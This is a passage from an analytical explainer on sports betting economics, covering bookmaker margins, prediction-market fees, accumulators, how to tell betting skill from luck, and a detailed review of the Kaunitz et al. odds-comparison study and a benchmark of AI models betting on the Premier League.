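When odds are off by one percentage point, the side with the longshot gains or loses a larger share of its stake. Suppose an outcome has a 10% chance, and someone backs it at odds that need an 11% chance to break even. The backer loses about 9% of the stake on average. The other side needs to win 89% of the time and wins 90%, so it gains about 1%. If the outcome has a 90% chance and the backer needs 91%, the backer loses about 1% and the other side gains about 11%.

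The losses of customers who accepted offers fit this pattern, growing sharply for the least likely outcomes. The gains of customers who posted offers are less clear. They came close to breaking even at most probabilities in bets on home wins, draws and away wins. In bets on the total number of goals, they made money when the accepting customer's chance of winning was above about 60%.

Whelan found that customers who accepted offers on likely outcomes in the second half made small but statistically significant profits. These profits were the counterpart of the heavy losses on longshots late in matches.

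An ordinary customer may not be able to earn the 0.6% by posting offers. Whelan's figures include only accepted offers, and other customers are quickest to accept overly generous ones. A newcomer's best offers may sit unmatched behind older ones at the same price. Much of the trading comes from automated programs, which can withdraw an offer faster than a person can when news arrives.

### Prediction-market fees

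Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Buying a contract at 40 cents is equivalent to betting at decimal odds of 2.50, with a raw implied probability of 40%. The two largest are Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange in the United States, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain.

Kalshi's general fee for accepting an offer, as set out in Allium's *Kalshi Fees*, is

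fee = 0.07 × number of contracts × price × (1 − price)

rounded up to the next cent. On 100 contracts this comes to $1.75 at a price of 50 cents, and $0.63 at either 10 or 90 cents, according to 0xinsider, whose figures match Kalshi's schedule of February 2026.

As a share of the stake, Kalshi's fee is 0.07 × (1 − price), with the price in dollars, so it is highest on the least likely outcomes. A hundred contracts at 10 cents cost $10, and the $0.63 fee is 6.3% of that. At 90 cents they cost $90, and the same fee is 0.7%. The fee per contract is highest at 50 cents, and InGame (2026), a trade publication, advises that Kalshi's fees favour contracts priced near 0 or 100. For someone with a fixed sum to stake, that is true only of contracts priced near 100.

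If the price equals the true probability, Kalshi's fee costs the same on average as a 7% commission on winnings, but the buyer pays it whether the bet wins or loses. Rounding adds to the cost of very small trades. On a single 10-cent contract, the fee rounds up to a whole cent, or 10% of the stake.

Customers who post offers pay either nothing or a quarter of the standard rate, depending on the market. That charge was once a flat 0.25 cents per contract, which was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent longshot, as InGame points out. The broker Robinhood charges a flat 2 cents per contract, which is 4% of the stake at 50 cents but 20% at 10 cents.

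Polymarket uses the same formula as Kalshi, with a rate of 0.05 for sports, and charges nothing for posting offers. According to Dune, a data platform, Polymarket first charged fees on January 7, 2026, when Italy's Serie A was among the few sports markets affected, and La Liga followed in late March. The sports rate was 0.03 in an earlier version of Polymarket's rules and had reached 0.05 before a general revision on November 20, 2026, which left it unchanged. Because the rates change often, anyone calculating returns on past bets needs the fee that applied on the day of each bet.

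The next table compares these fees with average losses at bookmakers for the four groups of bets shown earlier from Hegarty and Whelan's data. The fee columns assume that the price equals the true probability.

| Probability | Betfair commission (2%) | Polymarket fee | Kalshi fee | Average loss at bookmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 6.0% | 17% |
| 26% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 5.2% | 9% |
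| 48% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 6% |
| 63% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2% |

All three venues are far cheaper than bookmakers for bets on outsiders. For bets on strong favourites, Kalshi's fee alone is higher than the average loss at bookmakers, and Polymarket's fee is about the same as that loss. Someone who accepts an offer also loses part of the gap between buying and selling prices, and the table doesn't include this cost. The bookmaker figures cover 2011 to 2022, and margins at the end of that period were lower than the period's average.

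### Taxes on stakes and on profits

A tax on bookmakers can also lower the odds they offer, by an amount that depends on what the government taxes and how hard bookmakers compete. In the single-bookmaker model described earlier, the average payback is 93.5% for an even chance, with costs of 2% of stakes and errors of up to six points in bettors' estimates. A tax of 5% on all stakes raises the bookmaker's costs to 7%, and the most profitable payback falls to 91.1%, so bettors bear about half of the tax. If competition had already reduced the bookmaker's profit to nothing, the bookmaker would have to recover the whole 5% through lower odds.

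A tax on the bookmaker's gross profit, meaning stakes minus payouts, has a much smaller effect, because the odds that maximise profit before the tax also come close to maximising it afterwards. In the same model, a 20% tax lowers the payback by about a quarter of a percentage point. The growth in British betting after the 2001 switch to a tax on profits isn't enough to work out how much of either tax bookmakers passed on to bettors.

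### Kalshi's sports prices as probabilities

Two studies from 2026 tested whether sports prices on prediction markets can be read as probabilities. Both mainly cover American sports, so they are only indirect evidence about football.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, using the same kind of model as Koning and Zijm. In this model, a slope of 1 means that prices are neither too extreme nor too close to 50%. For Kalshi's sports contracts, the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10 at every interval within 48 hours of the close, 1.24 between a week and a month before the close, and 1.74 more than a month before. Ignoring the intercept, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 81% when the slope is 1.74. Prices for a match in the next day or two therefore need little correction, but long-range prices can be far too close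 to 50%.

In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) used 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from March to May 2026 to study prices in the last few hours of trading. Prices matched results well between about four hours and half an hour before the close, mostly while games were in progress, but not in the last ten minutes. In ice hockey, teams priced between 10 and 40 cents in those ten minutes almost never won.

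Moshrefi suggests that customers with losing positions overpay to get out of them. But part of the error may arise because the study measured time backwards from the end of the game, and nobody knew during play exactly when that would be. If a losing hockey team equalises late, the game goes into overtime, and trades from when the team was behind may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The last-ten-minutes group would then include too few comebacks, and the losing teams' prices would look too high even if they were fair.

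These results also seem to conflict with earlier work on Kalshi by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan. In *Research on Economics of Sports Betting*, Whelan summarises that work as finding that low-priced contracts produce big losses. But the study covered all kinds of events, and Le's results show that calibration varies a lot between them. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon, while weather prices shortly before the close were too extreme.

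### Combined bets

An accumulator, or parlay in the United States, combines several bets, called legs, and pays out only if all of them win. The odds are the legs' odds multiplied together. If each leg is independent and has a margin of m, the average payback on N legs is

average payback = (1 − m)^N

Whelan calculates in *Why Bookmakers Love Multi-Leg Bets* that a five-leg accumulator pays back 77% of the stake on average when each leg has a 5% margin. Five separate 20-cent bets with the same margin would pay back an average of 95 cents per dollar. The accumulator costs more because it stakes the winnings from each leg on the next, where the margin applies again.

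The favourite-longshot bias makes some accumulators much worse than others. If each bet had the same average loss as in the example match, an accumulator of five home wins at 1.30 would pay back about 91% of the stake on average, while one of five away wins at 10.00 would pay back 43%.

Many bookmakers increase the payout on long accumulators. Whelan cites a British offer that adds 2.5% for two legs and 55% for fifteen. If each leg has odds of 1.90 and a 50% chance of winning, a fifteen-leg bet pays back on average 46% of the stake without the bonus and 72% with it. A two-leg bet pays back about 92% with its bonus.

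Near misses may encourage people to try again. If each leg of a five-leg accumulator has a 50% chance, exactly four legs win five times as often as all five do. Bettors should therefore expect to fall one result short fairly often, and doing so isn't a sign of skill.

Some US states publish bookmakers' revenue from accumulators, which Americans call parlays, separately from their other revenue. *Compounding an Edge* (Whelan, 2026) reports that customers in New Jersey lost 19.2% of the money they staked on parlays in 2025 and 4.9% of the money they staked on other bets. Parlays attracted 32% of stakes but produced 65% of bookmakers' profits. A parlay of five bets, each with a 4.9% margin, would lose 22% of the stake on average, so compounding alone could explain a difference of this size. These figures cover all sports, and football accumulators in Europe may have different margins.

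Longer parlays on Kalshi had an additional markup. Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 parlays with the product of the latest prices of their legs. Each parlay's legs came from different games, and all were from the period when single prices were well calibrated. With two to four legs, the typical parlay cost almost exactly the product. The markup was 1% at five legs, 7% at eight and 22% at ten.

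Those parlays won less often than the markups imply. Parlays priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those at 40 cents about 30%. Parlays at those prices usually have few legs, and Moshrefi found hardly any markup on parlays with few legs. The sample covers only 15 days, and many parlays must have included the same games, so a few surprising results could have lowered the win rates of thousands of trades. The comparison with leg prices is more reliable because it doesn't depend on who won.

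Polymarket charges its 5% rate once on a combined bet, at the combined price. For five legs with a 50% chance each, the fee is about 4.8% of the stake. Making the same bets one after another and reinvesting the winnings would cost about 12% in fees. A markup in the combined bet's price could cancel this saving.

A bettor who can beat the odds might want to combine bets into a parlay, because the advantage multiplies with each leg, as the margin does. If each leg has an expected return of 1%, a five-leg parlay has an expected return of 5.1%. But parlays win far less often than single bets. Whelan compared the two for a bettor who has an advantage but dislikes risk, and found that a single bet is better when each leg's chance of winning is below about one third. Between one third and one half, two legs are best, and five legs make sense only if each has at least a 70% chance. These thresholds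 hardly change with the size of the bettor's advantage or dislike of risk.

Few popular legs are that likely to win. Whelan collected 55,351 odds from US bookmakers on players to score in Premier League matches in 2024/25. Of the 10% of bets with the shortest odds, only 29% won.

Whelan's comparison is also biased towards parlays, because the model allows the bettor only one bet. If the bettor is risk-averse and has a small advantage on each of two independent matches, optimal separate bets on two 50% chances are worth one and a half times as much to them as the optimal two-leg parlay. Separate bets are better at any probability below 100%, because one wrong result doesn't lose the whole stake.

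## Telling skill from luck in a betting record

Margins and fees make most bettors lose in the long run, but many make a profit for a while. If a large group of people bet at odds of 2.30 and lose 5% of their stakes on average, about a third of them will be ahead after 100 equal bets each. After 1,000 bets, about 8% will be. Anyone who follows thousands of tipsters will therefore find some with long profitable records, even if none of them has skill.

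### How far luck moves a return

A one-unit bet at decimal odds D makes a profit of D − 1 if it wins and loses 1 if it doesn't. If it wins with probability p, then

standard deviation of profit = D × √(p × (1 − p))

The expected return e is pD − 1, so p equals (1 + e)/D and the formula becomes

standard deviation of profit = √((1 + e) × (D − 1 − e))

Kaunitz and colleagues selected bets with average odds of 2.30. If a bettor has a true return of 5% at those odds, the profit on each bet has a standard deviation of √(1.05 × 1.25), or 1.15 stakes, which is 23 times the expected profit.

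The standard error of the average return over n equal, independent bets is 1.15/√n. A true return of 5% is two standard errors above zero when n is (2 × 1.15/0.05)², or about 2,100 bets. The next table gives the number of bets needed at other odds and returns.

| Odds | True return 2% | True return 5% | True return 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 2,900 | 420 | 90 |
| 2.30 | 13,100 | 2,100 | 530 |
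| 5.50 | 45,700 | 7,500 | 1,900 |
| 10.00 | 91,600 | 15,000 | 3,900 |

At ten bets a week, 2,100 bets take four years. Even then, a bettor with a true return of 5% has only an even chance of reaching the threshold, because the actual return will be below 5% half of the time.

Uneven stakes make a record less informative. Suppose someone places 90 bets of one unit and 10 bets of ten units. The ten large bets dominate the result, so the record is only about as informative as 33 bets of equal size.

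### Closing line value

A bettor can also judge a bet by its price. Closing line value is how much better the odds taken were than the closing odds:

closing line value = odds taken / closing odds − 1

Someone who backs a team at 2.10 and sees the odds close at 2.00 has a closing line value of 5%, whether or not the team wins.

The expected return is lower than 5%, because the closing odds contain a margin. If that margin is 2% and equal on all outcomes, the closing odds imply a probability of 0.98/2.00, or 49%, and the expected return is 2.10 × 0.49 − 1, or 2.9%. If the margin is 5%, the probability is 47.5% and the bet roughly breaks even. In general,

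expected return = (1 + closing line value) × (1 − closing margin) − 1

This estimate becomes reliable in far fewer bets than profit does, because it excludes the luck of the match. Suppose a bettor's true return is 2% and the estimates for single bets vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 8%. The average is two standard errors above zero after (2 × 0.08/0.02)² bets, which is 64. At odds of 2.30, reaching the same threshold from profit alone would take about 13,000 bets. Regulators' data show that bookmakers look at the same measure when they decide whose stakes to limit.

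A bettor can have good closing line value without skill. A large bet can cause a sharp bookmaker to lower the odds, and the bettor then appears to have anticipated a movement that the bet caused. At a soft bookmaker, promotional odds may return to normal after the bet is placed. Comparing every bet with the closing odds of a sharp bookmaker or an exchange, after removing the margin, avoids the problem with promotional odds but not the one with large bets.

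### When the closing odds are wrong

The shortcut works only if closing odds, with the margin removed, are nearly calibrated both overall and for the kind of bets the person makes. In the matches that Kaunitz and colleagues studied, average closing odds were accurate overall but implied a win rate 1.5 percentage points too high for the bets their strategy selected. At average odds of 2.30, a bettor relying on the closing average would have overestimated the return by roughly three percentage points.

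The premise that closing odds are accurate is weakest in a market with few informed bettors. For example, suppose a popular club in a minor league has a true chance of 45% of covering a half-goal handicap. The odds open at 2.10 on the club and 1.86 on its opponent. Supporters back the club, nobody with better information bets against them, and the odds close at 2.00 and 1.95.

| Early bet | Closing line value | True expected return |
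|---|---|---|
| Popular club at 2.10 | +5.0% | −5.5% |
| Opponent at 1.86 | −4.6% | +2.3% |

Here closing line value ranks the worse bettor above the better one. Collecting more bets would not help, because it would reduce random variation but not the error in the closing odds.

Some evidence suggests that late money can be uninformed. Dmochowski tracked prices and each team's share of bets at a large North American bookmaker over eleven weeks of Major League Baseball, and saw signs of uninformed betting emerging closer to the start of games. In American football, *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference in predictive value between opening and closing lines. But the line moved by two points or more in only about 10% of the games, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

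Even when odds move for good reason, the gain in accuracy is hard to detect in results. If home-win probabilities move by about two percentage points between opening and close, and every movement is justified, the closing odds explain less than 0.2% more of the variation in single results than the opening odds do. Whelan found that Premier League odds improved slightly before kick-off, which is consistent with this calculation but doesn't establish that all the movements were justified.

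Prices in busy football markets can also be wrong. Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2021), in *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*, found mispricing on a football exchange both before kick-off and during matches. This is consistent with Whelan's finding that Betfair's prices have no significant average bias.

A bettor on a minor league can't easily check whether its closing odds are accurate. With 300 matches a season, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is almost three percentage points, so the odds could be wrong by enough to turn a profit into a loss without anyone being able to tell. A good closing line value there is weak evidence of skill until profits support it, but it is a reason to keep betting small amounts and recording the results.

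### Early models and their profits

Closing line value measures whether a bettor anticipates market movements. Bets that a statistical model selects at the closing odds have a closing line value of zero by definition, and can be profitable only if those odds are wrong. Researchers usually test such models by simulating bets on past matches.

The best-known football model comes from Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*. They estimated each team's attacking and defensive strength from English league and cup matches played between 1992 and 1995. Their model adjusts the Poisson probabilities of low scores and gives older matches less weight, halving it about once a year. Simulated bets based on the model made a profit at bookmakers' odds from the 1995/96 season.

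Those odds were easier to beat than today's. Gross and Rebeggiani (2018) explain in *Chance or Ability?* that betting shops traditionally used fixed odds, which a panel of experts set about a week ahead and did not change as bets came in. Using the closing odds of 14 online bookmakers for the top two divisions in both England and Germany, they concluded that the modern market is surprisingly close to efficient.

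Constantinou and Fenton's "pi-ratings" (2013) give every team one rating for home matches and another for away matches. Hubacek's doctoral thesis (2024) explains that both ratings of both teams change according to the error in the predicted goal difference. The scale is logarithmic, so an error of five goals counts only 2.6 times as much as an error of one. Constantinou and Fenton reported a profit, after the bookmakers' margin, over five Premier League seasons from 2007/08 to 2011/12.

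Five seasons contain 1,900 matches. Even if a bettor placed one equal bet on every match at odds of 2.30, the return would have to exceed about 5% to be two standard errors above zero. A selective strategy places fewer bets, so it needs an even higher return.

### Accurate models and profitable ones

One model can be more accurate than another and still earn less money. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on each side of a handicap, so a bet must have a 52.6% chance of winning to break even. In nine matches out of ten, each side has a 50% chance of winning, and in the tenth, one side has a 60% chance.

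| | Ordinary matches (true chance 50%) | Mispriced matches (true chance 60%) | Mean squared error, in squared points | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 52% | 6.4 | No bets |
| Model B | 48% or 52% | 68% | 10.0 | +14% |

Model A is more accurate on average, but its estimates never reach 52.6%, so it never bets. Model B is less accurate in every ordinary match, but its errors there are too small to lead to a bet. It bets only on the mispriced matches, where its estimate is far too high but the bet is still favourable. This is one way a less accurate model can make the kind of profit that Wunderlich and Memmert described.

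Hubacek explains the bettor's advantage by ordering three numbers: the true probability, the bookmaker's estimate and the bettor's estimate. The bettor backs an outcome if their estimate is above the bookmaker's and bets against it if theirs is below. Ignoring the margin, the bet is good unless the bookmaker's estimate lies between the other two numbers. If all three numbers were random, the bookmaker's would be in the middle in only two of the six possible orders. The bettor would then win on average despite knowing no more than the bookmaker, because the bettor moves second and chooses which side to take.

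Real bookmakers' estimates are close to the truth, so this advantage is much smaller in practice. What the bettor needs is a model whose disagreements with the odds tend to point towards the bookmaker's mistakes. For someone who stakes in proportion to the disagreement, on contracts that pay 1 if the outcome happens,

average profit before margin = average of (model − odds) × (truth − odds)

where each term is a probability. A model that reproduces the odds exactly makes the first bracket zero, so it never finds a bet, however accurate the odds are. If it reproduces them with random errors, it does find bets, but the errors have nothing to do with the bookmaker's mistakes. The average profit before margin is then zero, and the bettor loses the margin. The chatbots whose World Cup forecasts closely tracked the odds would have had this problem.

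Accuracy still matters to anyone who stakes heavily, as the earlier Kelly example showed. If the odds have no margin and a bettor divides the whole bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to their estimated probabilities, its long-run growth rate equals the log loss of the odds minus that of the bettor's estimates. Hubáček and Šír give an example with two equally likely outcomes, which the bookmaker puts at 30% and 70% and the bettor at 70% and 30%. Both are equally wrong, so a bettor who stakes the whole bankroll this way sees no long-run growth. But if the bettor stakes only half the bankroll on each match, it grows by about 9% per match, and a series of small equal bets on the first outcome makes an average profit of 67% of the amount staked.

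### Training a model to disagree

If copying the odds is useless, a model rewarded for differing from them might do better. Hubáček, Šourek and Železný (2019), in *Exploiting sports-betting market using machine learning*, tried this on American basketball and reported positive cumulative profits over the 2007 to 2014 seasons.

The later study by Hubáček and Šír shows the trade-off more clearly. It covers 9,093 basketball games, with closing odds from the sharp bookmaker Pinnacle for the later seasons and odds from several bookmakers for the earlier ones. They trained a neural network with a penalty for errors in predicting the result and a reward for differing from the bookmaker's probability, and used a parameter to set the size of the reward.

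| Reward for disagreement | Correct winners | Return, equal stakes | Return, stakes balancing profit and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | +0.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | +1.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | +1.1% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

The bookmakers' favourites won about 69% of the time, so every version was less accurate than the odds. Moderate disagreement reduced the losses from equal stakes by more than four percentage points, which is good evidence for the general idea. The evidence for the 1.7% profit is much weaker. Hubáček and Šír call it statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.14 points, but that figure only measures how results varied when they trained the network ten times and bet on the same games. It leaves out the luck of the games themselves, which alone gives a standard error of about one point for 9,093 equal bets at even odds. Hubáček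 and Šír also tried six sizes of reward and two ways of staking, so the best combination would look good partly by chance.

### Betting during matches

In *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026) simulated bets at every minute of 280 Premier League matches in 2024/25. Their main model started from Betfair's prices at kick-off, so its forecasts were almost the same as the market's at that point. It then updated them using the score, red cards and number of shots. Betfair's prices remained more accurate throughout the match, with a log loss of 0.683 compared with 0.706 for the model.

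The model nevertheless returned 1.0% after 2% commission, over 37,467 bets. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.8% to 5.9%, about four times as wide as it would be if the bets were independent, because there were more than 130 bets per match and many won or lost together. The bets contain roughly as much information as 2,000 independent ones. If the true return were 1%, it would take about 18 full Premier League seasons for the measured return to be two standard errors above zero. Without the two most profitable matches, the simulation would have shown a loss.

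Another model in the comparison returned 2.5% with the same staking method, although it had the worst log loss of the models that started from Betfair's prices. It may be able to make a profit without accurate forecasts, but with so few matches the return could just as well be luck. Clegg and colleagues call the betting results preliminary and warn that a bettor might not have been able to get the recorded prices.

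### AI models with a bankroll

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI models a simulated bankroll to bet on the 2023/24 Premier League season. The models had past results, player statistics and odds, and wrote their own forecasting programs. They could bet on home wins, draws, away wins and the total number of goals, at closing odds with an overround of about 5.3%. Each model bet through the season five times. The table also includes three of the study's comparison strategies.

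| Bettor | Average number of bets | Change in bankroll |
|---|---|---|
| Human with football modelling experience | 39 | +5.1% |
| AI researcher new to betting | 140 | −4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 115 | −7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 202 | −11.2% |
| Dixon-Coles model | 249 | −15.4% |
| GLM-5 | 221 | −51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 | −66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 178 | −89.6% |

These percentages are changes in the bankroll, not returns on the money staked, so they can't be compared with the other returns in this section. They depend heavily on how much each bettor risked. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct staking formula but never used it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

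Besides staking poorly, all five models forecast less accurately than the odds on the bets they placed. Their log loss was worse by 0.016 for the best two and 0.080 for the worst. The season ended before the models' training did, so their training data may have included some of the results, but that would have helped their forecasts. Grady and colleagues told the models to follow systematic rules and saw no sign that they used known results to choose bets.

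One season is too short to rank the better performers. GPT-5.4's five runs ranged from a loss of 32.9% to a gain of 34.1% on the same matches. The experienced human made the only average profit in the table, but the average return on 39 equal bets at odds of 2.30 would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. By the human's own model, there was a 38% chance of losing money over those bets. The test also doesn't show how AI models newer than those from early 2026 would do.

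### Why good simulations fail

Anyone who tries enough rules on the same matches will find some that would have made money. Most of the AI models found profitable strategies in past data before the season started, then lost money with them. The experienced human designed about 260 variables and kept fewer than ten, because several that had worked for a few seasons failed in later ones.

Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022), in *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, reviewed 628 betting rules from studies of handicap markets, mostly for American football and basketball. If every rule were worthless, about 31 would still appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Many rules were also very similar, such as backing home underdogs in basketball with a handicap of 8.5 points and backing those with a handicap of 9.

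Vandenbruaene and colleagues recommend requiring three standard errors instead of two, and none of the rules was significantly profitable after costs by that standard. The stricter standard raises the number of bets needed from 2,100 to about 4,700 for the bettor with a true return of 5% at odds of 2.30. The review also found that profits tended to be smaller in studies with larger samples, as one would expect if the profits were mostly luck.

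*Short and long-term biases in European football pre-game betting markets* (Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher, 2020) points out that most studies of biased football odds cover only a few seasons. Published research may also leave out genuinely profitable models, because anyone who has one has a reason to keep it secret. Hubáček tells students in *Outcome Forecasting in Sports* that the best models are not published.

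Even a simulation with thousands of bets and a rule fixed in advance can use odds that nobody could have taken. Tests that use the highest recorded odds are especially vulnerable to this. With 30 bookmakers and three results, a database holds 90 odds for each match. If one in a thousand is too high because of a typing error or a late update, about 9% of matches contain at least one such error. A strategy that looks for unusually generous odds will pick out these cases.

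Recording the odds at the moment of the decision removes many of these errors. But it doesn't show that the bookmaker would have accepted the bet, or would keep accepting them from a customer who keeps winning. Only placing real bets can test that, and when Kaunitz and colleagues did so, bookmakers limited their accounts within months.

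## An experiment that won until the accounts were limited

Kaunitz and colleagues tested one betting rule four times, first on ten years of old odds and finally with their own money. The rule, which requires no knowledge of football, is to treat the average of many bookmakers' odds as the forecast and bet when a single bookmaker offers much higher odds.

### The rule

For each possible result of a match, the rule takes the consensus probability described earlier, which is one divided by the average odds of up to 32 bookmakers. It then subtracts 0.05 and calls for a bet if

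best odds on offer > 1/(consensus probability − 0.05)

Suppose the average odds on a home win are 2.10. The consensus probability is 47.6%, subtracting five percentage points leaves 42.6%, and one divided by 0.426 is 2.35. Under the rule, a bettor would back the home team with the bookmaker offering the highest odds if those odds were 2.40, but not if they were 2.30.

Most of the five points offset the bookmakers' margin. In the study's ten years of data, home wins happened about 3.4 percentage points less often than the consensus probability implied, so the estimated true chance here is 44.2%. A bet at 2.40 then has an expected return of 0.442 × 2.40 − 1, or about 6%. The remaining 1.6 points are a safety buffer.

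Five percentage points is a small share of a favourite's probability but a large share of an outsider's, so the rule is much stricter for long odds.

| Average odds | Best odds must exceed | Gap above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 1.39 | 7% |
| 2.10 | 2.35 | 12% |
| 3.40 | 4.10 | 20% |
| 5.50 | 7.59 | 38% |
| 10.00 | 20.00 | 100% |

Bookmakers' odds rarely differ by 20% on a draw or 100% on an outsider. In the ten-year test, 59.5% of the selected bets were on home wins, 38.4% on away wins and only 2.1% on draws. The rule therefore excludes most of the longshots on which bettors lose most heavily, although nobody designed it to.

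Kaunitz and colleagues chose 0.05 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.1. A value of 0.06 was equally profitable but produced half as many bets.

### Four tests

The first test applied the rule to the closing odds of the 479,440 matches described earlier. It produced 56,435 bets and a return of 3.5%. For comparison, the researchers simulated 2,000 bettors who each placed the same number of bets on random matches, with the same mix of home wins, draws and away wins, always at the best odds available. These bettors lost 3.3% on average, and each had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching the rule's profit.

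The random bettors are a slightly unfair comparison because they backed more longshots. Their average odds were 3.10, against 2.30 for the rule, so some of the difference of almost seven percentage points must come from the favourite-longshot bias. However, the rule's return of 3.5% over 56,435 bets is about seven standard errors above zero, which is too much to explain by the choice among ten or so values of one parameter.

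A real bettor can't rely on closing odds, because bookmakers stop taking bets shortly before the match. For the next test, the researchers recorded every change in the odds for 31,074 matches between September 2015 and February 2016. Between five hours and one hour before kick-off, the simulation placed a bet as soon as any odds met the condition. It made 6,994 bets, about 38 a day, and returned 9.9%, while random bets at the best odds roughly broke even.

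The researchers then tried "paper trading". A program scanned the odds and listed suitable bets on a web page, and a person checked on the bookmaker's site that the odds were still there but placed no bet. Finally, the researchers did the same with real money, staking $50 on each bet.

| Test | Bets | Won | Profit at $50 a bet | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds | 56,435 | 44.4% | $98,865 | 3.5% |
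| Odds 1 to 5 hours before kick-off | 6,994 | 47.6% | $34,932 | 9.9% |
| Paper trading | 407 | 44.5% | $1,128.50 | 5.5% |
| Real money | 265 | 47.2% | $957.50 | 8.5% |

The 9.9% return probably overstates what the rule can earn. For bets that win 47.6% of the time and return 9.9%, the break-even win rate is about 43.3%. The average odds implied a win rate of 46.5%, which would have returned roughly 7%. On closing odds, the predicted return was also about 7%, and the rule earned half of that.

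### Odds that had already changed

During paper trading, about 30% of the odds on the web page were gone by the time someone checked the bookmaker's site. To see whether this mattered, the researchers reran their simulation without a random 30% of the matches, and the rule was still profitable.

That check can't settle the question, because discarding bets at random doesn't change their average return. The odds that vanish are unlikely to be a random selection, since a bookmaker corrects its worst mistakes fastest, and those offer customers the best bets. Suppose the expected return is 15% on 30 of every 100 suggested bets and 3% on the other 70. The simulation would give an average of 6.6%. If the 30 best bets disappear before anyone can take them, the bettor's expected return is only 3%.

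Paper trading avoids this problem because it counts only odds that a person had seen at the bookmaker. Its 5.5% return is lower than the simulation's 9.9%, as expected if the best odds vanished first. But with 407 bets the standard error is about six percentage points, so the difference could also be due to chance.

The real bettors missed many opportunities beyond those 30%, because nobody was watching the page around the clock. The simulation placed about ten times as many bets over a similar period.

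### How much the real bets prove

The researchers compared all 672 bets, paper and real, with random bets from the same period. A random bettor had about a 1 in 11 chance of doing as well (p = 0.089), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Random betting loses money, so beating it is easier than making a profit. If the average odds were about 2.50, a bettor whose expected return is zero would make at least the combined profit of $2,086 about one time in ten. For the 265 real bets alone, the chance is about one in six. It takes thousands of bets to establish a return of this size, as shown in the previous section, and the bookmakers limited the accounts long before that. The live results are consistent with the simulations but are weak evidence on their own.

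Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. A profit of $957.50 on 265 stakes of $50 is a return of 7.2%, while the reported 8.5% would mean an average stake of $42.50. Bookmakers did cut some of the stakes, which may explain the difference, but the study's combined return of 6.2% is correct only if every stake was the full $50. The random bettors' average loss of $670 is 2.0% of 672 full stakes, but the reported figure is 0.7%.

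The dates conflict too. A table in the study dates the paper trading from March 6 to April 19, 2016, about six weeks, but the text describes three months of it, and a screenshot shows a range starting on January 22. The table dates the real bets from April 23 to September 18, 2016. The text puts both stages between April and July 2015, which must be a mistake, because the researchers had not yet begun recording live odds. The data files that Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner released with their code include odds for the live stages from March to November 2016.

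These discrepancies don't turn the profit into a loss, but they make the 8.5% figure, which news reports repeated, the least reliable number in the study.

### One bookmaker against the average

The simulations are good evidence that individual bookmakers sometimes offer odds that are too high, and that the average of their competitors' odds is accurate enough to identify them. They are not evidence that the researchers could forecast football better than the market, and the researchers don't claim that they could. They used the market's own forecast with a constant subtracted, and they say the rule doesn't need a better model than the bookmakers have.

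At closing odds, the average overstated the selected bets' win rate by 1.5 percentage points, about half of the apparent advantage. This error came from trusting the average too much when one bookmaker disagreed with it.

Kaunitz and colleagues suggest that a bookmaker might offer odds above the fair value to attract customers, or to draw bets on one team after taking too much money on the other. Slow reactions are another likely cause. If a striker is injured and 31 bookmakers adjust their odds within minutes, the remaining one is left offering the highest odds on the opposing team.

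Hegarty and Whelan object that betting at the best odds is "more a theoretical strategy than a practical possibility", because some of those odds are the promotions mentioned earlier, which have low maximum stakes, and because soft bookmakers generally cut off people who take only the best odds.

Their objection challenges the rule's usefulness more than its accuracy. Promotional odds are too high, so a $50 bet at those odds is a good one. But a simulation that stakes $50 on every one of thousands of promotions is unrealistic, because no soft bookmaker would keep a customer who bet that way.

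The rule's choice of matches may have made things worse. The screenshot of paper bets lists seven matches, including some in the Belarusian Cup, Oman's Sultan Cup and the Czech third tier. Little information is available on such matches, so bookmakers can disagree more about the odds. But few customers bet on them, so one who regularly does so at the highest odds in the market is probably easy to notice.

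In a similar example from tennis, an earlier article had reported profits from a betting model that included a "buzz factor", a measure of public attention to the players. Clegg and Cartlidge (2023) cleaned and extended the article's data and found that betting at the best available odds was still profitable in theory. Nearly all of the return came from individual bookmakers whose odds were out of line with the market, and almost none came from the buzz factor.

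### The rule on later odds

The closest replication of the study in football is a thesis at the University of Padua. Turchetto applied the same rule to the closing odds of 94,122 matches in 32 leagues, played between March 2012 and December 2021. The simulated bettor started with €1,000 and staked a fixed percentage of the current balance on each bet.

With the original 0.05 and stakes of 0.5%, bets on home wins turned €1,000 into €2,424 by the end of 2019, but only €583 was left two years later. Bets on away wins and bets on draws both lost money on average at every setting Turchetto tried.

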